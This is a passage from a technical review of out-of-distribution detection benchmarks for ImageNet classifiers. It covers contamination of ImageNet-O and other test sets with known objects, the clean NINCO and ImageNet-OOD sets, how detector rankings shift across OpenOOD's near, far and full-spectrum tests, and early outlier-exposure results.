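ImageNet-O has the same fault, which limits detectors' scores. *In or Out?* found known objects in about a fifth of the images checked. On a cleaned sample of 309 images, EVA02-L accepted 12.3% as in-distribution.

### Why scores from different papers often can't be compared

With a ResNet-50, MSP scored an AUPR of 16.2% on ImageNet-O in 2021, and the best of 21 detectors scored an AUROC of 79.5% in 2026. Most of the difference between these figures doesn't represent progress, because they use different metrics and detectors.

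AUPR can also differ greatly between papers. Liang, Hou and colleagues report an AUPR of 98.9% for MCM, with normal images as the positive class. If they used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the 2,000 outliers, random guessing would score 96.2%. With outliers as the positive class, it would score 3.8% on the same images, well below the chance level of the 2021 test.

The choice of known classes changes the task. When Liang, Hou and colleagues reduced the known classes from 1,000 to 100, MCM's AUROC rose from 79.5% to 90.9% with the same model and the same outliers. A shorter list gives an outlier fewer classes to be mistaken for. For instance, if triceratops isn't on the list, an image of a T-Rex is less likely to closely match a known class. Results with the original 200 classes therefore aren't directly comparable with results on all 1,000, even when both use AUROC.

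The normal images can differ too. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed 1,635 validation images that showed no known class or were too ambiguous to label. A detector might reasonably flag many of these, so leaving them in would worsen its score.

Small differences between detectors can also be due to chance. For a true acceptance rate p and n outliers, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 18% and n = 2,000 images, this is 0.9 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two papers is weak evidence that one detector is better.

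Some papers report only averages over several test sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) tests six networks, from a ResNet-50d to an EVA model, and averages the ImageNet-O results with those from five other sets. Such an average can hide poor results on ImageNet-O. In Wang and colleagues' tests of BiT, the energy score averaged 78.5% AUROC over four sets but only 63.6% on ImageNet-O.

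### Its place in current benchmarks

ImageNet-O is no longer part of the standard ImageNet test in OpenOOD, one of the main benchmark suites. Version 1.5, from 2023, uses SSB-hard and NINCO as its near outliers. NINCO is a set of 5,879 images that researchers checked individually for known objects. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (October 2026) also used these two sets for its ImageNet-1K tests, together with iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

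Individual papers still use ImageNet-O as an additional hard test. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes it among five test sets and describes it as sufficiently challenging. ImageNet-O is still challenging for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, but much less so for EVA02-L.

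## Known objects hidden in ImageNet-O and other test sets

About a fifth of ImageNet-O's images show an object from one of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, although the test treats them all as outliers. Researchers call this in-distribution (ID) contamination. The test counts an error when a detector correctly accepts such an image as normal.

The estimate comes from *In or Out?*, in which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of 11 test sets by hand. They counted an image as an outlier only if it contained no object from any known class, even in the background. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

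| Test set | Source of the outliers | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | An earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Close-up patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
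| OpenImage-O | Flickr photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

The ImageNet-O sample contained 309 clean outliers, which implies about 78 images with a known object and 13 unclear ones. Allowing for sampling error, probably between 16% and 24% of the images in the whole set contain a known object.

Only the last two sets were nearly free of known objects. People had checked each OpenImage-O photograph, and researchers had picked the plant species in the other set by hand. Places had the most known objects, even though researchers had picked its 50 categories for being absent from ImageNet-1K. Choosing classes carefully does not keep known objects out if the photographs show many things at once.

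### Contamination by category and by accident

Categorical contamination occurs when a class in the test set overlaps with a known class. For example, ImageNet-O includes pickles, which overlap with ImageNet-1K's cucumber class, and analytical balances, which overlap with its scale class. The hayfield category in Places overlaps with the hay class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which belong in ImageNet-1K's mushroom class.

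Incidental contamination occurs when the test class is new but a photograph also shows a known object. A picture of a flying fox, which is not a known class, may have oranges in the background. A table knife may lie next to a plate, and a picture in the "striped" texture category may show a zebra.

Removing overlapping classes from a test set does not remove every known object. Wang and colleagues removed four categories from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", because ImageNet-1K has classes for honeycombs and spider webs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein still found known objects in about 20% of the images in the remaining 43 categories.

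### Why filtering by class name fails

WordNet, the source of ImageNet's classes, arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. Deleting the 1,000 known classes of ImageNet-1K from the larger ImageNet leaves the classes above and below them in this tree. For example, it removes vulture but leaves king vulture, a more specific class. Galil and colleagues found that the larger collection also has a general bear class that includes brown bears, which are a known class.

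A stricter filter could delete every class above or below a known class in the WordNet hierarchy, but it would still miss some overlaps. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet its pictures mostly show German shepherds, a known breed. "Alley cat" causes the same problem with cats.

Some class names are also ambiguous. ImageNet-1K's orangutan class has two names, "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". A Sumatran orangutan fits the first but not the second, which refers only to the Bornean species. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein therefore accept an image as an outlier only if no class has a name that fits it.

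Filtering by name cannot find an orange in the background of an image. A classifier could search for such objects, but one that found them all would already have solved much of the problem the test is meant to pose. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein conclude that people must check every image to make a test set that is both clean and difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-O's final images by hand, yet some still contain known objects, so the people checking also need to look for all 1,000 classes across the whole picture.

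### How known objects distort a score

Let c be the share of test images with a known object, a the share of those images that the detector accepts as normal, and q the share of true outliers that it accepts. The measured error rate is then

measured rate = c × a + (1 − c) × q

A perfect detector accepts every known object and no true outliers, so a = 1 and q = 0. With c = 20.2%, it appears to miss 20.2% of the outliers.

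The test can also rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a weak detector accepts half of the images with known objects and 10% of the true outliers. Its measured rate is 10.1% + 8.0% = 18.1%. A stronger detector accepts 95% of the images with known objects and 5% of the true outliers. Its measured rate is worse, at 19.2% + 4.0% = 23.2%, because it recognises more of the known objects.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein give the example of a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision Transformer recognises the pole, a known class, with enough confidence to accept the image, and the test counts this as a mistake. A ResNet-50 has low confidence in every class, so it rejects the image, and the test counts this as correctly detecting an outlier.

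The best recent score on ImageNet-O is already lower than a perfect detector's. The formula gives about 40% for a when applied to the figures that Rozumnyi and colleagues report for EVA02-L (18.0% of the full set accepted and 12.3% of the cleaned sample). EVA02-L therefore seems to reject more than half of the images with known objects, perhaps because many of the objects are small or partly hidden. A better network could recognise more of them and get a worse score.

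#### Scores before and after cleaning

To measure the effect, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein tested detectors on the original samples and again on only the clean outliers. The table shows the share of images accepted by a vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of normal images:

| Test set | MSP, before | MSP, after | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after |
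|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 35.2% | 36.1% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| iNaturalist plants | 15.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The rates fell sharply on the two most contaminated sets and hardly changed on the two cleanest. On Places, the two methods looked almost equal before cleaning, but Mahalanobis distance was eight points better afterwards. On Species, more than 85% of the images counted as errors for one strong detector contained a known object.

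Cleaning changed the ImageNet-O results much less. These figures are for two vision Transformers with the same architecture and a higher image resolution than the one above:

| Pretraining | MSP, before | MSP, after | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 81.9% | 79.2% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | 63.0% | 58.3% | 35.2% | 29.1% |

The stronger network gained more because contamination raises the measured rate by c × (a − q), which is small when a detector accepts true outliers almost as often as known objects. Without pretraining, the network accepted about 80% of the true outliers. With pretraining and Mahalanobis distance, it accepted 29% of the clean outliers (90 of 309) but 56% of the images that the cleaning removed (51 of 91).

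Contamination therefore probably explains little of the poor performance of the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021, most of which were trained only on ImageNet-1K. It matters more for today's best classifiers, whose remaining errors on ImageNet-O may include many on images that contain known objects.

### Whether the confidence filter adds known objects

ImageNet-O's construction may have increased its contamination, because images that contain a known object are more likely to pass its confidence filter. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate images contain a known object. If the filter keeps 60% of those and 5% of the other 9,500, it leaves 300 images with known objects and 475 true outliers, which raises contamination from 5% to 39%.

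These numbers are only an illustration, and the effect on ImageNet-O is an inference that none of the studies here tests directly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides the closest evidence by examining test sets made from images that classifiers get wrong. Guo applied such filters to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and used a later relabelling to identify wrong labels. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers misclassified. When a classifier's prediction differs from the label, the prediction is sometimes correct, so selecting images that count as misclassified also selects mislabelled ones.

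ImageNet-O's filter is similar to Guo's filters because each image is implicitly labeled "unknown", and a confident prediction contradicts that label. But ImageNet-O's filter selects for high confidence, whereas Guo's select for wrong answers, so the size of the effect could differ.

People can also remove many of the faulty images afterwards. People chose ImageNet-A's final images by hand too, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. ImageNet-A's filter also considered only 200 classes, which weakened the effect when Guo applied the same rule to the validation images.

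Of the five test sets in the audit that came from ImageNet-21K, ImageNet-O had the lowest contamination. So if the confidence filter did concentrate known objects, the final selection by hand probably removed many of them.

### NINCO, a test set checked image by image

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a clean alternative. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the rest include food, household objects and scenes from other collections and websites.

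The researchers first decided whether each candidate class was outside ImageNet-1K, using WordNet's definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. For example, they ruled that a northern elephant seal is not a sea lion, partly because it has no external ears. They then inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of a known object or that they were unsure about. They also removed images that didn't show the intended object, such as photographs of an animal's tracks.

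It is hard to remember 1,000 classes, so the researchers showed a vision Transformer's top five predictions beside each image. This makes known objects easier to spot, but people may still overlook an object whose class is not among the five.

#### Results across detectors and networks

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein tested 26 classifiers with up to 11 detection methods each. They calculated the share of outliers accepted for each NINCO class and then averaged the 64 results, so that every class counts equally. One of the methods, relative Mahalanobis, takes the usual Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the image's distance from the training data as a whole. Some of the results are:

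| Network | Pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.4% | 85.9% | 69.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 64.7% | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 47.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| ViT-B | None | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 64.9% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 63.2% | 87.4% | 68.7% |

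Mahalanobis distance gave the best result of all with the pretrained ViT-B, but it beat MSP on only 15 of the 26 networks. Relative Mahalanobis beat MSP on 22. The advantage of a detection method therefore depends on the network, so a paper that tests only one network can be misleading.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped both MSP and the feature-based methods. However, more accurate classifiers weren't always better at detecting outliers. EfficientNet-B7, pretrained on about 300 million images, was slightly more accurate than the pretrained ViT-B (86.8% against 86.0%) but accepted far more outliers, even with its best detection method.

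ImageNet-21K also contains many of NINCO's subjects, so pretraining on it might help on NINCO because the model has already seen them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein compared the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K with those that don't, and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped. Prior exposure to the test classes is therefore a less likely explanation for the gains on NINCO, but it could still explain any gains on ImageNet-O, whose images all come from ImageNet-21K.

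The results vary widely between classes. With Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained ViT-B accepted no California pitcher plants but 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, usually as bagels. People also find the seals hard to identify, but a network trained on ImageNet-21K's labels recognised 92% of them as fur seals, so the pictures contain enough information to identify them.

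#### Synthetic unit tests

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also made 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images, including plain colours, stripes, noise and shuffled pixels. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on software. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. They recommend reporting the number of failures separately, because an average over many classes could hide them.

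Methods that do well on natural outliers often failed the tests. With Mahalanobis distance, ConvNeXt-B accepted every black, white and grey image, whether or not the network was pretrained, but with MSP it accepted none. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, though the pretrained ViT-B with Mahalanobis distance passed all 17 tests. These failures matter in practice because a covered lens or a broken camera can produce a completely black image.

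### Current use and remaining errors

Researchers have widely adopted NINCO but still use contaminated sets alongside it. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tests on both NINCO and the heavily contaminated SSB-hard, as OpenOOD version 1.5 does. *GHOST* (Boult, 2025) uses NINCO as a purpose-built test and moves older sets with alleged contamination to an extended evaluation. *NegRefine* (2025) tests on NINCO and on a combined set of the 2,715 clean outliers left from the audit.

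The older sets can still make detection look harder than it is. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues reported that EVA02-L, using the best of 21 detectors for each set, accepted 12.2% of the combined clean outliers, 16.9% of NINCO and 40.2% of Species. If 57% of Species images contain a known object, a perfect detector would accept that 57%, so the higher rate on Species than on NINCO doesn't show that the outliers in Species are harder to detect.

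The normal images have faults too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet-1K's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A wrong label doesn't affect a detection test if the image still shows some known object, but 3.8% of the images showed none. The usual cut-off lets a detector reject only 5% of the supposedly normal images. If it correctly rejects the images with no known object, they take up much of that 5%, so the cut-off has to be more lenient and more outliers are accepted.

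Even careful manual checks leave errors. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 474 validation images that the relabelling project's annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class, and found a known object in 197. The people who audited ImageNet-O and built NINCO may also have missed some known objects. If so, the true contamination of ImageNet-O is higher than 20.2%.

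## How the ranking of detectors changes with the source of the test images

A test set without known objects can still favour detectors that respond to the source of the images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) measured this effect in *ImageNet-OOD* by running the same detectors on outliers from two sources. When the outliers came from the larger ImageNet, newer detectors lost nearly all their advantage over MSP.

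### Building ImageNet-OOD

ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K. Like ImageNet-O, it comes from the same source as ImageNet-1K, but its images were not chosen using a classifier's confidence.

They first removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every class above or below one of them in WordNet's hierarchy. They also removed all living things, because WordNet arranges these inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, which belong to an ImageNet-1K class, but WordNet doesn't place "herbivore" above "cattle".

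The researchers also removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as familiar. For example, a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat fits one of its two categories. The researchers therefore replaced each known class with the broadest category that still separates it from the other known classes, and excluded everything in that category.

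Removing the overlapping classes and the living things left 5,074 candidates. Comparing each of them with 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million checks, so the researchers considered only the 2,874 that share a direct parent with a known class. For example, food processor and ice maker share the parent "kitchen appliance" with microwave, a known class.

They spent 20 hours selecting classes by eye and dropped those that people can't reliably tell from a known class. Violas look like violins unless the two are side by side, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. A final six-hour review removed images that seemed mislabelled.

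### The same detectors on two test sets

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The outliers came from ImageNet-OOD or OpenImage-O, the hand-checked set of Flickr photographs. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the networks. Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's features with the direction of each class's weights, and ASH-B is a version of ASH.

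| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

On OpenImage-O, five detectors beat MSP, with ASH-B 5.5 points ahead. On ImageNet-OOD, the same five ranged from 0.3 points below MSP to 0.9 above. The other three did worse than MSP on both sets, by a much larger margin on ImageNet-OOD.

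The researchers also looked at the images on which newer detectors disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag images that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to flag images containing text. More of the OpenImage-O images differed from ImageNet photographs in these ways, which could explain part of the two detectors' lead on that dataset.

However, the two test sets also differ in what their images show. ImageNet-OOD's classes are siblings of known classes, whereas OpenImage-O's outliers can show anything outside the 1,000 classes. The newer detectors might lose their lead on ImageNet-OOD simply because its objects are more similar to known ones. The claim that they respond to appearance therefore needs support from other tests.

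### Tests of sensitivity to appearance

Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 known classes. They measured how far each image lies from the closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on another photo collection. They then split each set into 100 groups of images at similar distances and calculated each group's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet-1K images.

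At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct had higher AUROCs on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-OOD. In other words, they separated paintings of known objects from ordinary photographs more easily than they separated photographs of new objects. The researchers fitted a straight line to the results for each set:

AUROC = α + β × distance

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for the two datasets also did not overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP. The difference in α equals the gap at every distance only if both lines have the same slope, and the distances depend on the network used to measure them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

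Flagging a painting may be reasonable if the classifier gets it wrong. The researchers therefore also counted how often detectors rejected images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They set each cut-off to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions:

| Detector | Correct ImageNet-1K images rejected | Correct ImageNet-C images rejected | Correct ImageNet-R images rejected |
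|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

Every detector rejected many altered images that needed no warning, but MSP rejected the fewest. ViM was about four points worse than MSP on ordinary photographs, but 32 points worse on ImageNet-C and 27 points worse on ImageNet-R.

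For example, a ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich in a photograph with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, the energy score, ViM and ReAct all ranked the picture as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. MSP still ranked the picture as more normal than 95.3% of the outliers, but the figure fell to 83.7% for the energy score, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. This is a single picture, so it doesn't show how often such drops occur.

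#### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has learned nothing from the training images, so a detector based on its outputs should have an AUROC of about 50% on any test set. Yang and colleagues checked this with seven detectors and five untrained ResNet-50s. The detectors ranked heavily blurred photographs as more anomalous than ordinary ones, and heavily noisy photographs and ImageNet-R pictures as less anomalous. The AUROC stayed close to 50% only on ImageNet-OOD.

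Blur and noise evidently change an image enough to shift these scores without any learning. Training may change which cues matter, so the test doesn't show that a trained network relies on the same ones. The test's most useful result may be for ImageNet-OOD, where it suggests that the set's low-level statistics are similar to those of ImageNet-1K. The published test doesn't include OpenImage-O, so it can't show whether that set differs more in appearance.

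### When the classifier's mistakes count as outliers

Some researchers want a detector to do failure detection, which means flagging every image that the classifier gets wrong, whether it shows a new object or a known one. MSP beat the eight other detectors in all five of Yang and colleagues' failure-detection comparisons. With ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, MSP scored 86.9% and the maximum logit scored 84.1%, although the maximum logit was slightly better at detecting new objects.

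The reason is that the two detectors treat misclassified ImageNet photographs differently. If the classifier is right on a share a of normal images, the ordinary AUROC splits into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct images vs outliers) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified images vs outliers)

The AUROC for correctly classified images was 86.9% with MSP and 86.3% with the maximum logit. For misclassified images, it was 54.7% and 61.8%, respectively. At a classifier accuracy of 76%, the overall AUROC is 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit's overall AUROC is higher because it ranks misclassified images as more normal, and it is no better at separating new objects from correctly classified images. This would be a disadvantage for someone who wants the detector to warn of classification errors.

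### Matched sources and clean sources

Taking outliers from ImageNet-21K limits covariate shift but makes contamination more likely, as the audit by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein showed. Images from other sources can be cleaner, but differences in how people collected them may help a detector tell them apart from in-distribution images.

NINCO's main advantage is its image-by-image cleaning, and it also includes many animals and plants. OpenImage-O is larger, fairly clean and not limited to a fixed list of subjects. Yang and colleagues object that NINCO and OpenImage-O may contain hidden covariate shifts, because these datasets have too few images or classes or were collected differently from ImageNet. Their pictures of texture-like and text-like outliers support this objection for OpenImage-O, but they give no comparable evidence about NINCO.

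ImageNet-OOD is the better choice for testing whether a detector keeps its advantage when the photographs look alike. But it contains no living things, so it can't test whether a detector flags an unknown species, which is a common need in wildlife monitoring and one of the hardest cases in NINCO. A detector could do well on unfamiliar kitchen appliances and still accept a fur seal as a sea lion.

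Its cleaning was also faster than NINCO's. It took six hours for 31,807 images, or about 0.7 seconds per image if one person looked at them all. At that speed, it would have been easy to miss known objects in the background, although the careful choice of classes should have removed most of the systematic overlaps.

### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD

OpenOOD version 1.5 shows a similar change in ranking. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group, and iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. These are the AUROCs of some detectors with a ResNet-50:

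| Detector | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

Among the 19 methods that work on an ordinary trained network, MSP ranked 15th on far OOD and 7th on near OOD. ViM led MSP by 7.5 points on far OOD but trailed it by 3.9 on near OOD. ASH ranked first on both, though its lead was much smaller on near OOD.

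The groups reflect measured difficulty, so detectors should score lower on near OOD, but that doesn't explain why their ranking changes. One possible reason is covariate shift in the far sets, and another is that near outliers are more similar to known objects. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near sets as having only semantic shift, but this is too strong for NINCO, whose images come from several other collections. SSB-hard does come from ImageNet-21K but is heavily contaminated.

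ReAct beat MSP here but trailed it by 16 points on ImageNet-OOD. Its settings may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used the settings ReAct's developers recommended for all 13 networks, whereas OpenOOD chooses settings using validation images. The outliers among those images come from OpenImage-O, a far set, so this may favour settings that work well on far OOD.

#### The full-spectrum test

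OpenOOD's full-spectrum test keeps the same outliers but adds altered and newly collected images of known classes to the normal images. For ImageNet-1K, the additions are 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same 1,000 classes. They make up just over half of the normal images. A detector that flags paintings or blurred photographs of these classes as outliers gets a lower score.

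Most methods lost more than ten points on near OOD. The table shows MSP and two newer detectors, GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for each class:

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
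| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

MSP fell behind both of them on near OOD. MOS, which trains the classifier with broad groups of classes as well as individual ones, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It was three points below MSP in the standard test but five points above it in the full-spectrum test.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that newer detectors are more sensitive to appearance than MSP. The rule may hold for the detectors that Yang and colleagues tested on altered images, but those did not include GradNorm, SHE or MOS. The scoring also matters, because a detector loses points for flagging normal images even when the classifier gets them wrong, and the ResNet-50 misclassified 46% of the full-spectrum normal images. MSP tends to flag misclassified images, which counts against it here but in its favour in failure detection.

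Training on altered images reduced the problem. AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each training image, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC on near OOD from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the comparison. AugMix raised MSP's AUROC by only 2.4 points.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) offers an explanation for the changing ranks. The paper calculated Mahalanobis distance on the features of four ImageNet-1K networks, using only the directions of variation that worked best for each test set. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But for one vision Transformer, the 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A detector's weighting of the directions has to be set without knowing which outliers it will meet, so it will suit some test sets better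 than others. The paper also found that ViM did not consistently beat MSP.

#### Vision-language models

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in source by taking both known and outlier classes from ImageNet-1K in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. Their ImageNet-X test uses 500 classes as known and the other 500 as outliers, and splits closely related classes between the two groups, such as Dalmatians (known) and Great Pyrenees dogs (outliers). ImageNet-FS-X adds altered images to both groups.

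The table gives AUROCs for four detectors based on CLIP. The common group is OpenOOD's far group, and the hard group is OpenOOD's near group. CLIPN teaches CLIP to recognise statements that an object is absent, and NegPrompt learns text prompts for unknown objects from 16 pictures per known class.

| Detector | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
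| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |

A different detector did best on each of the first three tests. NegLabel led on the common outliers but did worse than MCM, the CLIP version of MSP, on ImageNet-X. The cause may be NegLabel's word list rather than the source of the images, because the list probably lacks the closely related classes that serve as outliers in ImageNet-X.

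Adding altered images lowered the scores of all nine detectors in the study by four to seven points but hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.90). This suggests that covariate shift affects the ranking less when both the normal images and the outliers contain it. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, only the normal set gains altered images, so a detector's sensitivity to appearance directly lowers its score.

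Some gains over the simplest detector remain on ImageNet-OOD. In tests of CLIP by Liang and colleagues, LogitGap beat MCM by 1.9 points on ImageNet-OOD and by 2.9 points on NINCO. GL-MCM, which also examines parts of the image, beat MCM by 2.4 points on NINCO but did 1.0 point worse on ImageNet-OOD.

#### Stronger image classifiers

Rozumnyi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest challenge to the finding that newer detectors barely improve on MSP. The outliers in their test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, come from ImageNet's own validation images, so they share a source with the normal images. These are AUROCs for some of the networks and detectors. The last column is a version of relative Mahalanobis distance that first scales every image's features to the same overall length:

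| Network | MSP | Energy | ViM | ASH-S | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.8% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 70.4% | 74.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 73.7% | 71.6% | 76.8% | 55.7% | 80.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| EVA02-L | 74.4% | 68.9% | 81.9% | 65.4% | 84.2% |

With the ResNet-50, the result resembled the one on ImageNet-OOD. ViM, the energy score and ASH-S, another version of ASH, did no better than MSP. With the three stronger networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM beat MSP by three to eight points and relative Mahalanobis++ beat it by six to ten. On all three, ASH-S did far worse than MSP. The 13 networks behind the ImageNet-OOD result were all convolutional and had no such pretraining, so that result shouldn't be extended to every classifier.

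No detector is best for every kind of outlier, even when the network stays the same. With EVA02-L, seven detectors each had the lowest share of accepted outliers on at least one of 14 existing test sets. A variant of Mahalanobis distance with the same feature scaling came first on six of the test sets, including NINCO and OpenImage-O, but not on ImageNet-OOD.

#### Continuing disagreement about altered images

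Researchers still disagree about whether a detector should respond to appearance. *ClusterMine* (2025) holds that an ideal detector is sensitive to new classes but robust to covariate shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make a network unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise treats ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution.

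*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the full-spectrum test, where these images count as normal, and reports that ASH-S did best among methods that modify a network's activations. Flagging a sketch of a dog lowers a detector's score on this test but raises it on tests that count the sketch as an outlier, so rankings from the two kinds of test can't be combined.

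## Outlier exposure on ImageNet-sized problems and with pretrained models

Most of the gains from outlier exposure were measured on small images, with classifiers of 10 to 200 classes. Early results on larger photographs were mixed. In the outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues cut the mean FPR95 of a scene classifier trained on Places365 from 63.5% to 28.2%. But the appendix of the ImageNet-O paper, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, reports that the method's developers could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K with 224-by-224-pixel images, although it had worked on Tiny ImageNet's 64-pixel images. The appendix gives neither scores for the failed attempts nor a reason for the failure.

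### What improved on Places365

For the scene classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for five epochs, with 512 outliers from ImageNet-22K in each step. The mean hides large differences between the eight test sets. FPR95 here is the share of normal scenes wrongly flagged:

| Test outliers | MSP alone | With exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 37.1% | 9.4% |
| Black-or-white noise | 60.4% | 13.5% |
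| Blobs | 73.7% | 0.1% |
| Icons and emojis | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Textures | 84.1% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet-1K objects | 86.3% | 65.3% |
| Scenes from 69 new categories | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On the four photographic sets at the bottom of the table, the mean fell from 69.4% to 50.7%, a much smaller improvement than the headline figure. Scoring with H(U; p), which uses every class probability, further lowered the mean over all eight sets from 28.2% to 19.6%.

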